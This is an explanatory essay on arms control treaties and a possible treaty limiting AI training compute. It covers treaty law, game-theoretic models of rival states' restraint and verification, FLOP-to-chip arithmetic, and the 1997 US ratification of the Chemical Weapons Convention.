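# Arms control treaties, rivals' incentives and the verification of limits on AI training compute

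## What is an arms control treaty, and what would it mean to limit AI training compute?

An arms control treaty is a written agreement in which states accept limits on their weapons. It can limit how many weapons a state holds, which kinds it builds or tests, and where it puts them. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against each other's missiles. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

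Some researchers propose a similar treaty for artificial intelligence (AI) that would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. No such treaty exists. Whether one could work depends on whether one state's commitment changes what its rivals want to do, whether states can check that the others comply, and whether the precedents, mainly from nuclear and chemical weapons, apply to AI.

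### Cooperation between potential enemies

In the late 1950s, most Americans who thought about military policy treated it as separate from disarmament. The political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that most people who worked on disarmament believed either that it had to wait until the superpowers quarrelled less or that it would itself end the quarrel. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin instead argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that the essence of arms control was "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies". Even hardened cold warriors would have granted that the superpowers had some common interests, but Schelling and Halperin saw such interests in military policy itself, where most people saw the sharpest conflict.

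Their main argument concerns surprise attack. Suppose two states both prefer peace, but each has missiles that can destroy the other's on the ground, so the side that fires first gains a great deal. If one state comes to believe that war is likely, it has a reason to strike first, because it expects to be attacked if it waits. The other state sees the preparations and reasons the same way. Both would be safer if neither could gain by striking first, and they can arrange that together without trusting or liking each other. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay first published decades earlier, Schelling (2005) concluded that collaboration with an enemy can improve a state's own military posture. He and Halperin also wanted to make the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and to limit the violence if war came anyway, two aims that the Arms Control Wonk blog post *Defining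 Arms Control* (2009) quotes from their book.

Jervis points out that wars can also start because a state looks weak, and gives British conciliation before 1939 as the example. A state facing an aggressive rival may want to keep that rival's forces vulnerable, which is dangerous according to Schelling's argument about surprise attack. Rivals can still cooperate in such cases, as when both sides in the Second World War held back from using poison gas, but they have less room to do so.

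### Disarmament, stability and advantage

Jervis also observed that any theory of arms control must rest on a theory of why wars happen. *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses this observation to group the literature under three purposes.

People who blame war on arms industries, armed services and the attitudes they spread want arms control to bring disarmament. They value a treaty both for removing weapons and for weakening the groups that profit from them, so they often support a modest treaty as a first step. Their critics reply that military establishments grow out of political disputes, and that a state that disarms before settling its disputes may invite attack.

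The second purpose, and the one closest to Schelling and Halperin's thinking, is stability, which depends on the kinds of weapons each side has. Large missiles in fixed sites are good at destroying other missiles and easy to destroy, so they give an advantage to the side that shoots first. Missiles on submarines don't create this advantage because they are hard to find. A treaty that serves stability well therefore restricts fixed missiles of this kind and permits submarine missiles. Some scholars doubt that anyone can sort weapons this neatly, or that governments pay attention to the difference.

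Others think that certain states are more warlike than others. On that view, peace depends on keeping those states weaker, and the purpose of arms control is to gain an advantage over them. A government with this aim looks for terms that burden its rival more than itself, and it expects to drop the treaty once the terms no longer favor it. One objection is that scholars disagree about which states are warlike.

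One treaty can serve all three purposes, as the ABM Treaty did. In President Nixon's government, Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought missile defences were destabilising and wanted a ban. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American technology was superior and wanted to build defences at a dozen sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase, and the Vice President broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system, so they began to favour a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to the level that Congress would fund at home. When the Senate later seemed more willing to pay, they pressed for a ratio of four American sites to one Soviet site.

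The final treaty allowed each side two sites, which the parties later reduced to one. It also left both free to do research short of testing and to withdraw if their "supreme interests" required it. Smith and Rogers could see this as a lasting limit on a dangerous technology, and Laird and Packard as a pause until the politics improved. Advocates of nuclear disarmament came to support the treaty in the 1980s, arguing that deep cuts in missiles were possible only while defences stayed small. A rival therefore cannot tell from the signature alone whether a government wants lasting restraint or is buying time.

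### From negotiation to withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets out the general rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the document is called. A state's obligations change from one stage of the treaty process to the next.

**Negotiation.** Governments usually prepare for years, sometimes decades, before formal talks begin. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts, examined ten treaties, and found that states negotiate because it serves their interests and that trust helps but is not essential. Small groups do much of the work because the subject is technical. The negotiators then adopt a text with the consent of every participating state or, at an international conference, normally by a two-thirds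 vote. Even a state that voted for the text is not yet bound by its limits.

**Signature.** A definitive signature by itself binds a state to a treaty once the treaty is in force, while a simple signature leaves that decision to a later act of ratification (Bradley 2012, *Treaty Signature*). After a simple signature, the state has no duty to ratify the treaty or carry it out, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (International Atomic Energy Agency, *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*). This interim duty lasts until the state makes clear that it will not join. A government that had given only a simple signature to a limit on training compute could probably keep training large models in the meantime, although lawyers might argue about a rush to finish an enormous run before the limit took effect.

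**Ratification** is the formal act, after signature, by which a state declares to other states that it consents to be bound by a treaty. People often confuse it with the approval that a government may first need at home. In the United States, the President ratifies treaties, not the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), senators vote on a resolution of ratification, which needs two-thirds of those present and allows the President to proceed. The President may still decide not to ratify, according to the U.S. Senate's account of the process. The Foreign Relations Committee can also decline to act on a treaty, which then stays before it from one Congress to the next. When a state ratifies, it may attach reservations, which are statements that exclude or change some provisions for itself, unless the treaty forbids them or they would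 undercut the treaty's purpose.

**Entry into force.** A treaty becomes binding on its parties at the time set in its text, usually after a certain number of ratifications or after ratification by named states. If the text sets no time, every state that negotiated the treaty must first consent to be bound. Until the treaty enters into force, a state that has ratified it, much like a signatory, must not defeat its purpose, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed. This makes ratifying first less risky than it may appear, because the first state may have to observe the limits alone only if the treaty can enter into force without its rival.

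**Implementation.** Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and none may use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If one side seriously violates a treaty between two states, the other may suspend or end it. If a treaty has more parties, the others can respond to a serious violation by suspending or ending it by unanimous agreement. Under the United Nations convention, a single party may also suspend its own obligations if one state's breach radically changes the position of all the rest. A breach of arms limits would often meet that test, since a state that disarms while another secretly rearms is in a very different position from the one it accepted.

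A state's right to withdraw from a treaty depends mostly on the treaty's exit clause. If there is none, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Once a state has withdrawn from a treaty, it has no further obligations under it but is still responsible for earlier violations. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) contrasts the United States' open withdrawal from the ABM Treaty under President George W. Bush, which gave Russia notice, with Russia's covert violation of the INF Treaty while it remained a party. Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, would have preferred that the United States stay in the ABM Treaty, but he considers covert violation more damaging to trust. He suggests much longer notice periods for future agreements.

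### Treaties and political commitments

States also make promises that are not law, which the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) calls non-binding instruments or political commitments. They do not change legal obligations, but they can create moral and political pressure to comply, and they sometimes serve as a draft for a later binding agreement.

In the United States, "treaty" means only an agreement that has gone through the Senate, and such agreements make up less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the Second World War. Most of the others are executive agreements, which the President concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote but which are still binding in international law. A compute limit could take any of these forms. The choice would affect how quickly governments could agree on the limit and how much a rival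 could rely on it.

### Training compute and why it is a candidate for limits

To train an AI model, a developer runs a very large amount of data through a program and adjusts the program's internal numbers, many billions of them in the largest models, until its outputs improve. This work is all arithmetic, and it is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step on a chip. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Developers use AI chips, which perform a great many of these steps at the same time, and house them by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the power supply, cooling and cabling to run them as one machine.

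A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must declare a training run, accept monitoring of it, or not carry it out. Runs below the threshold face no new rules, so the limit would mostly not affect universities and small companies.

People worry about what a finished AI model can do, but nobody can yet inspect one and reliably establish its properties for a suspicious outsider. This is the main reason for limiting training compute instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, describes this weakness in current techniques and explains why it is better to check hardware. The most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, and the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. The chips are physical objects in large installations,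 so they are easier to find than data or algorithms. They can also be counted and their speed measured, and a government can withhold them, unlike a file, which anyone can copy. Few companies make them, and one, TSMC of Taiwan, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

The same brief also describes two problems with this approach. Some governments already use export controls to deny chips to others, so a rival may suspect that a system for tracking chips is another attempt to gain an advantage by keeping it behind. A developer could also avoid the limits by renting data centre capacity in a country outside the agreement.

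### From FLOP to chips

A limit in FLOP is abstract, but inspectors would have to look for buildings and machines. Simple arithmetic connects the two. For example, a training run might use 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) over 90 days, on chips with a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips never sustain their top speed, because they have to wait for data from memory and from one another. The share of top speed they achieve is called utilisation, and it is 40 percent in this example.

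1. Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds.
2. To finish in that time, the chips together must perform 10^26 ÷ 7,776,000, or about 1.29 × 10^19, operations per second.
3. Each chip delivers 40 percent of 10^15, which is 4 × 10^14 operations per second.
4. The developer therefore needs 1.29 × 10^19 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or about 32,000 chips.

The run takes about 7,900 chip-years, meaning that 7,900 chips would need one year to complete it. A limit on training compute differs from a limit on chips, because a developer with a quarter of the hardware can reach the same total by running it four times as long. Faster chips also reduce the number needed. If chip speed doubles, 16,000 chips can do the original run in 90 days. An outsider may not know the utilisation, in which case counting chips and days gives only the maximum size of a run. For the 32,000 chips, that maximum is 2.5 × 10^26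 operations, which they would reach only by running at full speed for the whole 90 days.

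## When does one state's restraint make its rival more willing to hold back?

Suppose one state ratifies a treaty that limits training compute and complies with it. Its rival can accept the same limit or carry on with ever larger training runs. The rival's choice depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both states hold back, both race, only the rival races, or only the rival holds back. Game theorists, who study choices in which each side's result depends on what the other does, write this ranking as numbers called payoffs, with higher numbers for the outcomes the rival prefers.

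### Three games

The table shows the rival's payoffs in three games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the first state ranks its own outcomes the same way the rival does.

| Game | The rival's choice | Payoff if the first state restrains itself | Payoff if the first state races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | Restrain | 4 | 1 |
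| Stag hunt | Race | 3 | 2 |
| Deadlock | Restrain | 2 | 1 |
| Deadlock | Race | 4 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival always does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the first state holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. The first state has the same incentive, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British army memo from 1903 that makes a similar argument about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. A line to Seistan would give Britain a defensive advantage if only Britain built one, or Russia an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but it would still be much better off than if Russia had built alone. The memo therefore recommended building. Jervis points out that it never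 mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which a treaty could have secured.

The stag hunt is named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters all eat well if they stay at their posts and trap a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The rival in this game likes mutual restraint best. If it is sure that the first state will hold back, it holds back too, because 4 is better than 3. If it expects the first state to race, it races, because 2 is better than 1. So credible restraint by one state changes the other's best reply. A state that can hold back first, where its rival can see, has good reason to do so, since it can expect 4 from restraint and only 2 from racing. Holding back first in the prisoner's dilemma would leave it with 1.

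In deadlock, the rival prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, perhaps because it expects to win or because it thinks racing does it little harm. It would refuse even a perfectly enforced treaty, which a rival in the prisoner's dilemma would accept. Nuclear arms control may now be close to this situation. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders of the great powers do not see the lack of an agreement as very harmful. It took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the danger of nuclear war vivid during the Cold War, and he finds nothing comparable in recent years.

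A government that sees an AI race as a catastrophe may still want to race if its rival holds back. If mutual racing is the worst outcome for both states and racing alone is still the best for each, they are playing what game theorists call Chicken. Jervis explains that in this game a state gives way when it expects the other to stand firm. One state's restraint then gives the other a reason to race. A shared fear of an AI race would make restraint spread only if governments also came to believe that winning the race alone was worse than stopping together.

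Among other things, these games leave out the fact that states can choose how far to hold back and that officials in one government may disagree about what they want, as they did over the ABM Treaty. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states that have no authority above them. The games are still useful for identifying what someone must believe about a rival to predict that it will reciprocate a first act of restraint.

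### How sure the rival has to be

A rival in the stag hunt rarely knows whether the first state's restraint is real. Let p be the probability the rival assigns to its being real. Calculating with p requires payoffs that measure how much the rival cares about each outcome, not just the order in which it ranks them.

- If the rival restrains itself, it expects 4p + 1(1 − p), which equals 1 + 3p.
- If it races, it expects 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p.

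Restraint is at least as good for the rival as racing when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, where p is the probability it assigns to the first state being sincere. This requires p to be at least one half. A rival that puts the probability at 40 percent will race, even though it likes mutual restraint best and the first state may be sincere.

The required confidence rises with the harm the rival would suffer if it held back alone. If that payoff were −2 instead of 1, p would have to be at least 0.8. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind competition between states, and his account of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb shows how much this fear can affect a state's decisions. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union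 got the bomb first. The two groups could have agreed on the chance that the Soviet Union would hold back and still have disagreed about whether to build.

This is why ratification without verification may change nothing. Suppose 100 governments have ratified a limit, and 30 intend to keep it while 70 intend to cheat. A rival that knows only that a government has ratified gives it a 30 percent chance of being sincere, and races. Now suppose inspectors catch 60 percent of cheaters and never accuse an honest government. They catch 42 of the 70, so 58 governments receive a clean report, and 30 of those are sincere. The rival's confidence in a government with a clean report is then about 52 percent, just enough for it to hold back. Inspection can therefore change the rival's choice even if it misses many cheaters, although in the harsher example above, where the rival needs 80 percent confidence,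 inspectors would have to catch about nine cheaters in ten.

Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot rule out a later change of intentions, but it can relieve immediate worries and warn of danger. However, the access that proves a state's restraint may also expose it to attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman centre a model on this trade-off.

The first state's view of its rival matters too. Jervis notes that a hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to expect him to leave, and so more likely to leave themselves. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) find that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones can trap states in conflict. It may therefore help if both governments see the same inspection results, so that each knows what the other has been told.

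### What repetition adds

Because rivals face each other repeatedly, a state in the prisoner's dilemma has a reason to hold back that it would lack in a single round. Each state can hold back until it discovers the other cheating, then race forever. The rival must then weigh what it would gain by cheating before discovery against what it would lose afterwards.

To compare the two, game theorists use a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. A state with a δ of 0.9 values a payoff of 10 in the next period as much as 9 now. Suppose cheating goes undiscovered for n periods.

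1. If the rival restrains itself for ever, it gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
2. If it cheats, it gets 4 in each of the first n periods and 2 in every later period. The total is [4(1 − δⁿ) + 2δⁿ]/(1 − δ).
3. Restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − δⁿ) + 2δⁿ, and the right-hand side simplifies to 4 − 2δⁿ.
4. Restraint therefore holds if δⁿ ≥ 1/2.

With a discount factor of 0.9, δⁿ is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the treaty can survive only if the other side discovers cheating within six periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is thirteen periods.

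The answer also depends on how much a state gains by cheating. If racing alone were worth 7 instead of 4, δⁿ would have to be at least 0.8, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the other side would have only two periods to discover the cheating. A secret training run that gave its owner a large lead would be such a case. A lasting lead would also weaken deterrence, because the other side might no longer be able to punish the cheating by racing. The discount factor also reflects the chance that the rivalry will continue in its present form. A government that expects the next few years to decide the contest will put little weight on retaliation after that.

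The threat of retaliation works here only if restraint is conditional. If a state ratified a limit and kept to it whatever its rival did, the rival would get a payoff of 4 in every period by racing and have no reason to hold back. An unconditional promise could work in the stag hunt, where the rival mainly needs reassurance, but in the prisoner's dilemma the rival must also expect to lose something by racing. Both sides must also expect the rivalry to continue. If they knew which round would be the last, both would race in that round, because neither could be punished afterward. Retaliation would then be no threat in the round before, so both would race in that round too, and so on back to the first.

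Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, recommends strategies that make states care more about the future, and stresses that states must be able to tell cooperation from cheating. Under a rule of permanent retaliation, one mistaken accusation ends the treaty for good. A milder rule, such as retaliating for a fixed time, would make the treaty more likely to survive mistakes but would deter cheating less.

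States can also make cheating less tempting by dividing an agreement into small steps, an idea Jervis takes from Schelling. At each step, each side can see whether the other has done its part, and a state that is cheated loses little. In a compute agreement, governments might first declare their largest data centres, then admit inspectors to a few of them, and only later accept a cap. This would work less well if a step gave away something a state could never get back, such as the location of a secret facility.

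### What ratification can change

**Restraint can be a signal.** A government that wants mutual restraint has to distinguish itself from one that only pretends to want it. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that costly signals can do this if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

The payoffs above show why a signal of sincerity must hurt an insincere government more than a sincere one to be informative. Suppose a sincere government has the stag-hunt payoffs and an insincere one has those of the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival doubts them, both types end up in a race and get 2. If the rival believes them and holds back, the sincere government also holds back and gets 4, while the insincere one races alone and also gets 4. Both types therefore gain 2 from being believed, so both would send a signal that lowered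 their payoff by 1, and neither would send one that lowered it by 3. The rival learns something only from a signal that lowers the sincere government's payoff by less than 2 and would lower the insincere one's by more than 2.

A ratification ceremony probably doesn't meet this test, because a government that means to cheat can hold one almost as easily as an honest government can. Placing AI chips under foreign seals comes closer, because a government that intends to leave the chips idle gives up little, while a cheat loses most of what it hoped to gain. A hard domestic fight over ratification might also meet the test, if only a government that valued the treaty would take it on.

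Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory because scholars disagree about whether such signals work. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, expect even well-meaning states to end up competing. Other scholars expect these states to find a signal that is risky enough to be believed but not too risky to send. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* reports strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts. This is good evidence that people can follow the logic when an experimenter sets the payoffs. But governments have to guess each other's payoffs, and they risk much more than laboratory subjects do.

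Accepting inspection can be a signal of this kind. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification*, argue from the history of the INF Treaty that a state which lets inspectors in is already showing trust by making itself vulnerable. They link the Soviet Union's acceptance of inspection to a change in how much its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, trusted the United States. If they are right, a state may need some trust before it will agree to be verified, so verification cannot simply replace trust.

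**Restraint can remove a threat to the rival.** A state's efforts to make itself safer often make others less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the King that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey saw the British navy as purely defensive, but Germans knew that it could also seize their colonies and cut off their trade.

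If a rival races mainly out of fear, a state's restraint can remove its motive. Restraint can also make the rival safer if the agreement fails. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because it would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack. In the stag hunt above, raising the rival's payoff for restraining alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers how confident it must be that the other state will hold back, from one half to one third. However, a better-protected rival is harder to coerce and may use its safety to act more aggressively elsewhere.

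Governments easily miss this effect because they know their own intentions. When the US Senate considered the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a state planning aggression had anything to fear from it. Jervis cites their exchange as an example of how a state comes to treat a rival's alarm as proof of guilt. A government that considers its own data centres defensive may likewise mistake a rival's build-up in response to them for evidence of ambition.

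**A rival may take advantage of restraint.** In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that stops alone raises its rival's payoff from 2 to 4. Even a rival that would accept mutual restraint may hold out for something in return. Weisiger argues that supporters of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow all have to worry about seeming too eager, because the other side may then demand concessions in unrelated disputes. Russian opponents of new nuclear talks, for example, may want to save the talks as a bargaining chip for negotiations over Ukraine. He thinks other states and international organisations can help by proposing talks, so that none of the main powers has to take the lead, but he sees limits to what such pressure can achieve.

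### Committing without going first

A treaty can spare states much of this risk if it enters into force only after enough states, or particular states, have ratified it. This condition, called a minimum participation rule, works like a fundraising campaign that collects pledges only if they reach a target.

Suppose that two states in a prisoner's dilemma are considering a treaty that takes effect only after both ratify it, and that both would then comply. If both ratify, each gets 3. If either refuses, the treaty never takes effect, both keep racing, and each gets 2. Ratifying can therefore leave a state better off but not worse off, whereas a state that stopped on its own would get 1 if its rival kept racing. In practice this protection is less complete, because a state that has ratified has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it waits for the treaty to take effect.

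Conditional entry does not help in deadlock, where the rival prefers the race to the treaty. It also does not remove the temptation to cheat once the treaty is in force, so the parties still need verification and a way to respond to violations.

Such rules are common in treaties. Almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Some treaties count only the states that matter most. *Final provisions of Conventions*, a guide from the International Labour Organization, describes maritime conventions that require ratifications from countries with merchant fleets above a certain size. In some cases, the convention's text says this condition is meant to encourage early ratification. A compute treaty could use a similar test and take effect only once the states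 that hold most of the world's AI chips have ratified it.

The evidence that minimum participation rules work is encouraging but limited. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that these rules make it easier for states to ratify multilateral treaties when they are unsure whether others will cooperate. This fits the reasoning above, but ratification does not show that states will comply. A compute limit that needed both the United States and China would also differ from a treaty with dozens of interchangeable members, because no number of other ratifications could replace either country.

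Choosing the minimum number of participants is difficult. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt point out in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* that when an institution governs only its members, each state may hope that the others will join and do the work, so the original dilemma moves from complying to joining. They compare rules that require every state to join, require only some, or try for every state first and then accept fewer. Unanimity works best once it is in place, but it lets a single state block the agreement. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) ask in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* why states accept a minimum at all, including when some of them will never sign.

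A rule that protects each state from having to go first can also give every state whose ratification is required a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, cannot enter into force until every state listed in its Annex 2 has ratified it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIV* explains that if ratifications are slow, a special conference may look for ways to speed them up, but it must decide by consensus and stay within international law. The conference can encourage a reluctant state to ratify, but it cannot waive the requirement that it do so.

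### Treaties that enforce themselves

No world government exists to force states to keep their promises. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, concludes that states can commit only to things that they want to do anyway or can make each other do by threatening punishment. The economist Scott Barrett responds to the same problem by requiring that a treaty be self-enforcing, meaning that no party can do better by leaving or breaking it, given what the others will do.

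In the prisoner's dilemma, a state can believably threaten to resume racing if its rival does, because it would then get 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. A threat to race forever is less believable. After a few years of racing, both states would gain by returning to restraint, which gives each of them 3, and a state that expects to be forgiven for cheating has less to fear. A treaty might therefore work better with a limited penalty that the injured state would be willing to carry out in full.

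Negotiators can also make a treaty self-enforcing by asking for very little. Bernauer and colleagues cite an example that the political scientist George Downs and his co-authors used in 1996. Negotiators got everyone to agree to the Mediterranean Plan against pollution by dropping any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. Bernauer and colleagues doubt that a treaty must always weaken its rules to gain wide membership, because treaties can be demanding in several ways. Still, if a compute limit were set well above any training run that developers were planning, every major state might accept it without having to hold back.

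If a state gains by arming whatever its rival does, the rival's restraint won't make it hold back unless someone changes the payoffs. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) describes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as an attempt to change them for many pairs of local rivals at once. In the paper's model, a state that arms alone gets z − c, where z is the intensity of the rivalry and c is the cost of nuclear weapons. It gets 0 if neither side arms, −c if both do, and −z if only its rival does. If z is 5 and c is 2, the state gains 3 by arming, whatever its rival does. To persuade it to join the treaty, the nuclear powers must offer rewards for joining and threaten penalties for staying out, worth at least 3 to it in total. They must also deter it from joining and then cheating.

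States with weak rivalries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for what it offered, such as access to nuclear technology. Others needed additional pressure or assurances. South Korea gave up a plan to buy a plant that could separate plutonium after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor project and promised to keep its troops in the country. A few states, including India, Pakistan and Israel, stayed out. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden did not want nuclear weapons but that its choice would depend on whether West Germany acquired them.

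In Verdier's model, the superpowers provide the rewards and impose the penalties. Under a limit on training compute, they could do the same for smaller countries by offering or withholding access to chips. No more powerful state could do this for the United States and China, so each would have to give the other enough reason to stay in the agreement.

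## What did rivals do when one state ratified first, or refused?

Three American decisions offer some evidence on these arguments. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons before any treaty banned them. In 1997 the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention ahead of Russia, and in 1999 the Senate refused to approve the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Each time, people argued about how other states would respond, so we can compare their expectations with what followed.

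### The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in 1993 and was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, which set the date at 29 April 1997. The treaty would take effect that day even if the United States and Russia, which had the two largest stockpiles, had not ratified it.

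The Senate had been considering the treaty for 41 months by then. Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* describes how Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty and chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, finally accepted a compromise that let senators vote on a resolution he had written, with 33 conditions. Both sides had accepted 28 of them. The treaty's supporters called the other five "killer" conditions because they would have kept President Clinton from ratifying it, but a simple majority could strike each one.

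Two of the five would have made the United States wait for its rivals. One required the President to certify first that Russia had ratified the treaty, complied with two earlier chemical weapons agreements with Washington and stopped all its chemical weapons activities. The other required ratification by China, North Korea, Libya, Syria, Iran, Iraq and every state that sponsored terrorism.

Supporters thought waiting would backfire. In the debate of 23 April (Congressional Record, 1997), one senator quoted Clinton's view that the best way to secure Russian ratification was for the United States to ratify. Edward Rowny, a retired general and arms negotiator, had testified that an American refusal would give the Russians an excuse "on a silver platter". The senator admitted that some Russian officers wanted to keep chemical weapons because their conventional forces were close to collapse, but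 he said officials in Moscow grudgingly acknowledged that only American ratification would force them to deal with the problem. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian scientist who had exposed the Soviet chemical programme, expected Russia to follow because he thought Moscow did not want the Americans to dominate the new treaty organisation while it made its first important decisions.

Supporters did not expect all the other states on the list to join. They wanted to isolate those that stayed out, and they objected that the condition would let Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi decide when the United States could join.

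Opponents mostly made a different prediction, about whether members would comply. In another speech in the Congressional Record, the speaker asked whether anybody really believed that Iran would be a responsible party. Spring (1997), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, quoted former CIA director James Woolsey, who could not promise high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. Spring also noted that China and Russia could veto any penalties in the UN Security Council, and he called the April deadline artificial because the United States could join later. Three former defence secretaries, Donald Rumsfeld, James Schlesinger and Caspar Weinberger, testified against the treaty. Schlesinger called it a "feel-good treaty", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997).

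Spring's most serious charge was that the United States would lose a deterrent. He argued that in the Second World War, states with chemical weapons had hesitated to use them against enemies that also had them. This was a weak argument against ratification, because the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons and would continue to do so whatever the Senate decided. That existing policy matters for interpreting the case, because ratification changed American legal obligations and gave inspectors access but took away no weapon that the armed forces planned to keep.

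The Senate struck out all five conditions and approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Trent Lott, the majority leader, voted for it after Clinton promised in writing to be prepared to withdraw if other members abused the treaty's provisions on sharing chemical technology and defences. The United States deposited its ratification the next day. The other main states in the debate acted as follows.

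| State | Date of deposit | Timing compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3 September 1996 | Almost eight months earlier |
| United States | 25 April 1997 | |
| China | 25 April 1997 | Same day |
| Pakistan | 28 October 1997 | Six months later |
| Iran | 3 November 1997 | Six months later |
| Russia | 5 November 1997 | Six months later |

On 25 April, just after the Senate vote, the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, postponed ratification, citing "very difficult economic conditions" (RFE/RL, 1997). The reason was convenient but also plausible, because Russia had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and members had to pay to destroy their own stocks. The Duma said it would return to the treaty in the autumn, and it did.

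The supporters' prediction came true within about six months, but it is harder to show that American ratification was the cause. India had already joined without waiting for the United States, China or Pakistan. China's legislature had approved the treaty in December 1996, four months before the Senate voted, but the government deposited its ratification on the same day as the United States. It may have been waiting for the United States, but the approaching deadline would explain the timing just as well.

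That deadline mattered because the first members would set up the organisation, choosing its Executive Council and appointing its director-general at a conference due to open in The Hague on 6 May. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright warned that if the United States stayed outside the treaty, it would have no seat on the council and no American inspectors. Other governments had the same reason to hurry. Twelve states, including China and South Korea, deposited their ratifications in the four days between the US ratification and the treaty's entry into force, bringing the number of original members to 87. A wish to take part from the start explains this rush better than a wish to follow the Senate's example. It explains Russia's behaviour less well, since Russia missed the deadline. Pakistan, Iran and Russia then ratified within nine days of one another, shortly before the members' second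 conference in December, so the organisation's calendar may have influenced them too.

Trade gave states another reason to join. Members may not sell the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, and three years after the treaty took effect the ban widened to a second list of chemicals with more commercial uses. Albright said staying out would cost the American chemical industry $600 million a year in business. American negotiators had wanted these restrictions to put pressure on states such as Libya and Iraq, but the restrictions pressed any government that cared about its chemical exports, including the American one. They also make it hard to separate the effect of trade from that of American ratification. Being cut off from a group of chemical suppliers hurts more when the United States belongs to the group, so the Senate's vote probably strengthened the pressure on the states still outside.

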